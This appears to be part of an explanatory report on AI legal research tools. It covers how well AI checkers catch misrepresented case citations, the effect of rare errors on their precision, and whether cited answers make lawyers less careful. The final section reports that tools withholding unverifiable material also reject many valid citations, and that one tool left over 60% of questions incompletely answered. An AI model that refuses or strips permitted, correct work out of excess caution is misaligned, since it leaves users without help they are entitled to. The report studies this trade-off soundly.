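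No similar filter exists for citations that misrepresent a real case. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 81% of Verma's substituted cases. If 5% of citations misrepresent a real case and an AI checker catches them at that same rate, about 17% of 20-citation briefs would still contain at least one.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Errors are far more common in benchmarks than in a careful lawyer's brief, so checkers look more precise on benchmarks than they would be in practice. Suppose 2% of 1,000 citations misrepresent a case. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about 16 of the 20 bad citations. It flagged 4.1% of the valid citations in Verma's court opinions, and at that rate it would also raise about 40 false alarms. Only about 16 of its 56 flags, or 29%, would be correct.

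Precision is *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *r* is recall, *f* is the false alarm rate and *p* is the error rate. The table applies this formula to two of the models, using Verma's results for substituted cases.

| Share of citations that are wrong | Claude Opus 4.6: share of flags that are correct | GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning: share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 87% |
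| 10% | 69% | 43% |
| 2% | 29% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 3% |

A checker with low precision can still be useful. At a 2% error rate, Claude would flag about one citation in a 20-citation brief and GPT-5.4 about three, and a lawyer can read that many cases fairly quickly. The greater danger is that the lawyer may stop taking the flags seriously after a few dozen false alarms. Some apparent false alarms may be justified, because the three legal analysts who reviewed samples of Verma's citations agreed with the expected labels only 84–88% of the time.

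If a legal research tool makes fewer errors but the checker doesn't improve, a larger share of the checker's flags will be false.

### Do citations make lawyers less careful?

A grounded tool may lower the risk in each answer, but lawyers may also check its answers less. Which effect is larger depends on how much the tool reduces each type of error.

Suppose a lawyer catches 90% of the errors in a chatbot's answers. A grounded tool that makes 90% fewer errors would leave the same number uncaught even if the lawyer stopped checking. If the tool only halves the number of errors, the lawyer must still catch 80% of the remaining ones to match that result. A closed corpus with good lookup software could plausibly achieve a 90% reduction in invented cases. The reduction is probably much smaller for misrepresented authority, and a working link to a real case makes that kind of error easier to overlook.

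Direct evidence on how lawyers check cited answers is scarce. In the closest study, a randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, students using Vincent AI handed in about as few hallucinations as students without AI. If the citations made students careless, the effect was too small to cancel out the tool's advantages. But the trial doesn't show how many cases the students opened, and students in an experiment may check more carefully than a lawyer facing a deadline.

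Williams describes another study, in which law professors generally preferred AI answers about contract law to answers from fellow professors. The study did not measure whether the preferred answers were correct, but it suggests that even experts can find AI answers persuasive, which is concerning if they judge an answer by how it reads.

The court cases show that lawyers sometimes trust these tools too much, but not how often. Omid Khalifeh cited the reputation of Lexis+ AI when explaining an invented case, and Lenden Webb said a salesperson had ruled out hallucinations in CoCounsel. Automatic checks can also lead lawyers to trust a tool too much. If a checker reports that a page "explicitly says" something, a lawyer may not open the page, and a partner with a complete audit report may not ask how the software reached its conclusions.

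Other lawyers have become more cautious. In a 2026 industry survey that Black cites, 84% of legal professionals said reduced trust in AI results had significantly or moderately affected their firm's adoption of AI. According to Legal Tech Monitor, a litigator at one of the ten largest firms said three people must now sign off on every filing, and the associate who writes a brief must attest to checking every citation and holding. Most of the lawyers caught with invented cases come from smaller firms, which may not have three people to review each filing.

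### Refusing to answer

A vendor can reduce errors further by having the tool withhold anything it can't verify, but the tool will then withhold correct material too.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured this trade-off for web links in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They gave three models a program that tests whether a link works and let them correct their answers. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller OpenAI model did much worse because it kept suggesting links that the program had already rejected. This is a good reason to let software enforce the result instead of relying on the model to act on it.

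The program couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. When the researchers opened a sample of 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked but accessible. Deleting every unclassified link would therefore have removed mostly good ones. A legal tool would likewise have to choose whether to delete citations to unpublished rulings that its database doesn't hold.

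Checks on meaning can wrongly reject even more valid citations. Verma gave the models stricter instructions to verify that the cited page supported the claim. GPT-4o-mini then caught 83% of the wrong pages in court opinions, but also rejected 64% of the valid citations. In a brief with 20 valid citations, a product that deleted everything this model rejected would remove about 13 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 5% of the valid citations under the same instructions, but caught just 52% of the wrong pages.

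Deleting only the citation can make an answer worse if the unsupported statement stays, as the Stanford researchers suspected had happened with Westlaw. The tool should remove the statement too, or show the lawyer why it could not verify the citation. A lawyer with access to Westlaw or Lexis would probably prefer the explanation, since they can look up the case themselves. For someone without a lawyer or a paid database, removing the statement may be safer.

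Vendors have a commercial reason to keep their tools from refusing too often. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the Stanford questions, and few firms would pay for a general research tool that did the same. Refusing also doesn't help when the search has missed a decisive case, because the passages it did find may seem to answer the question.
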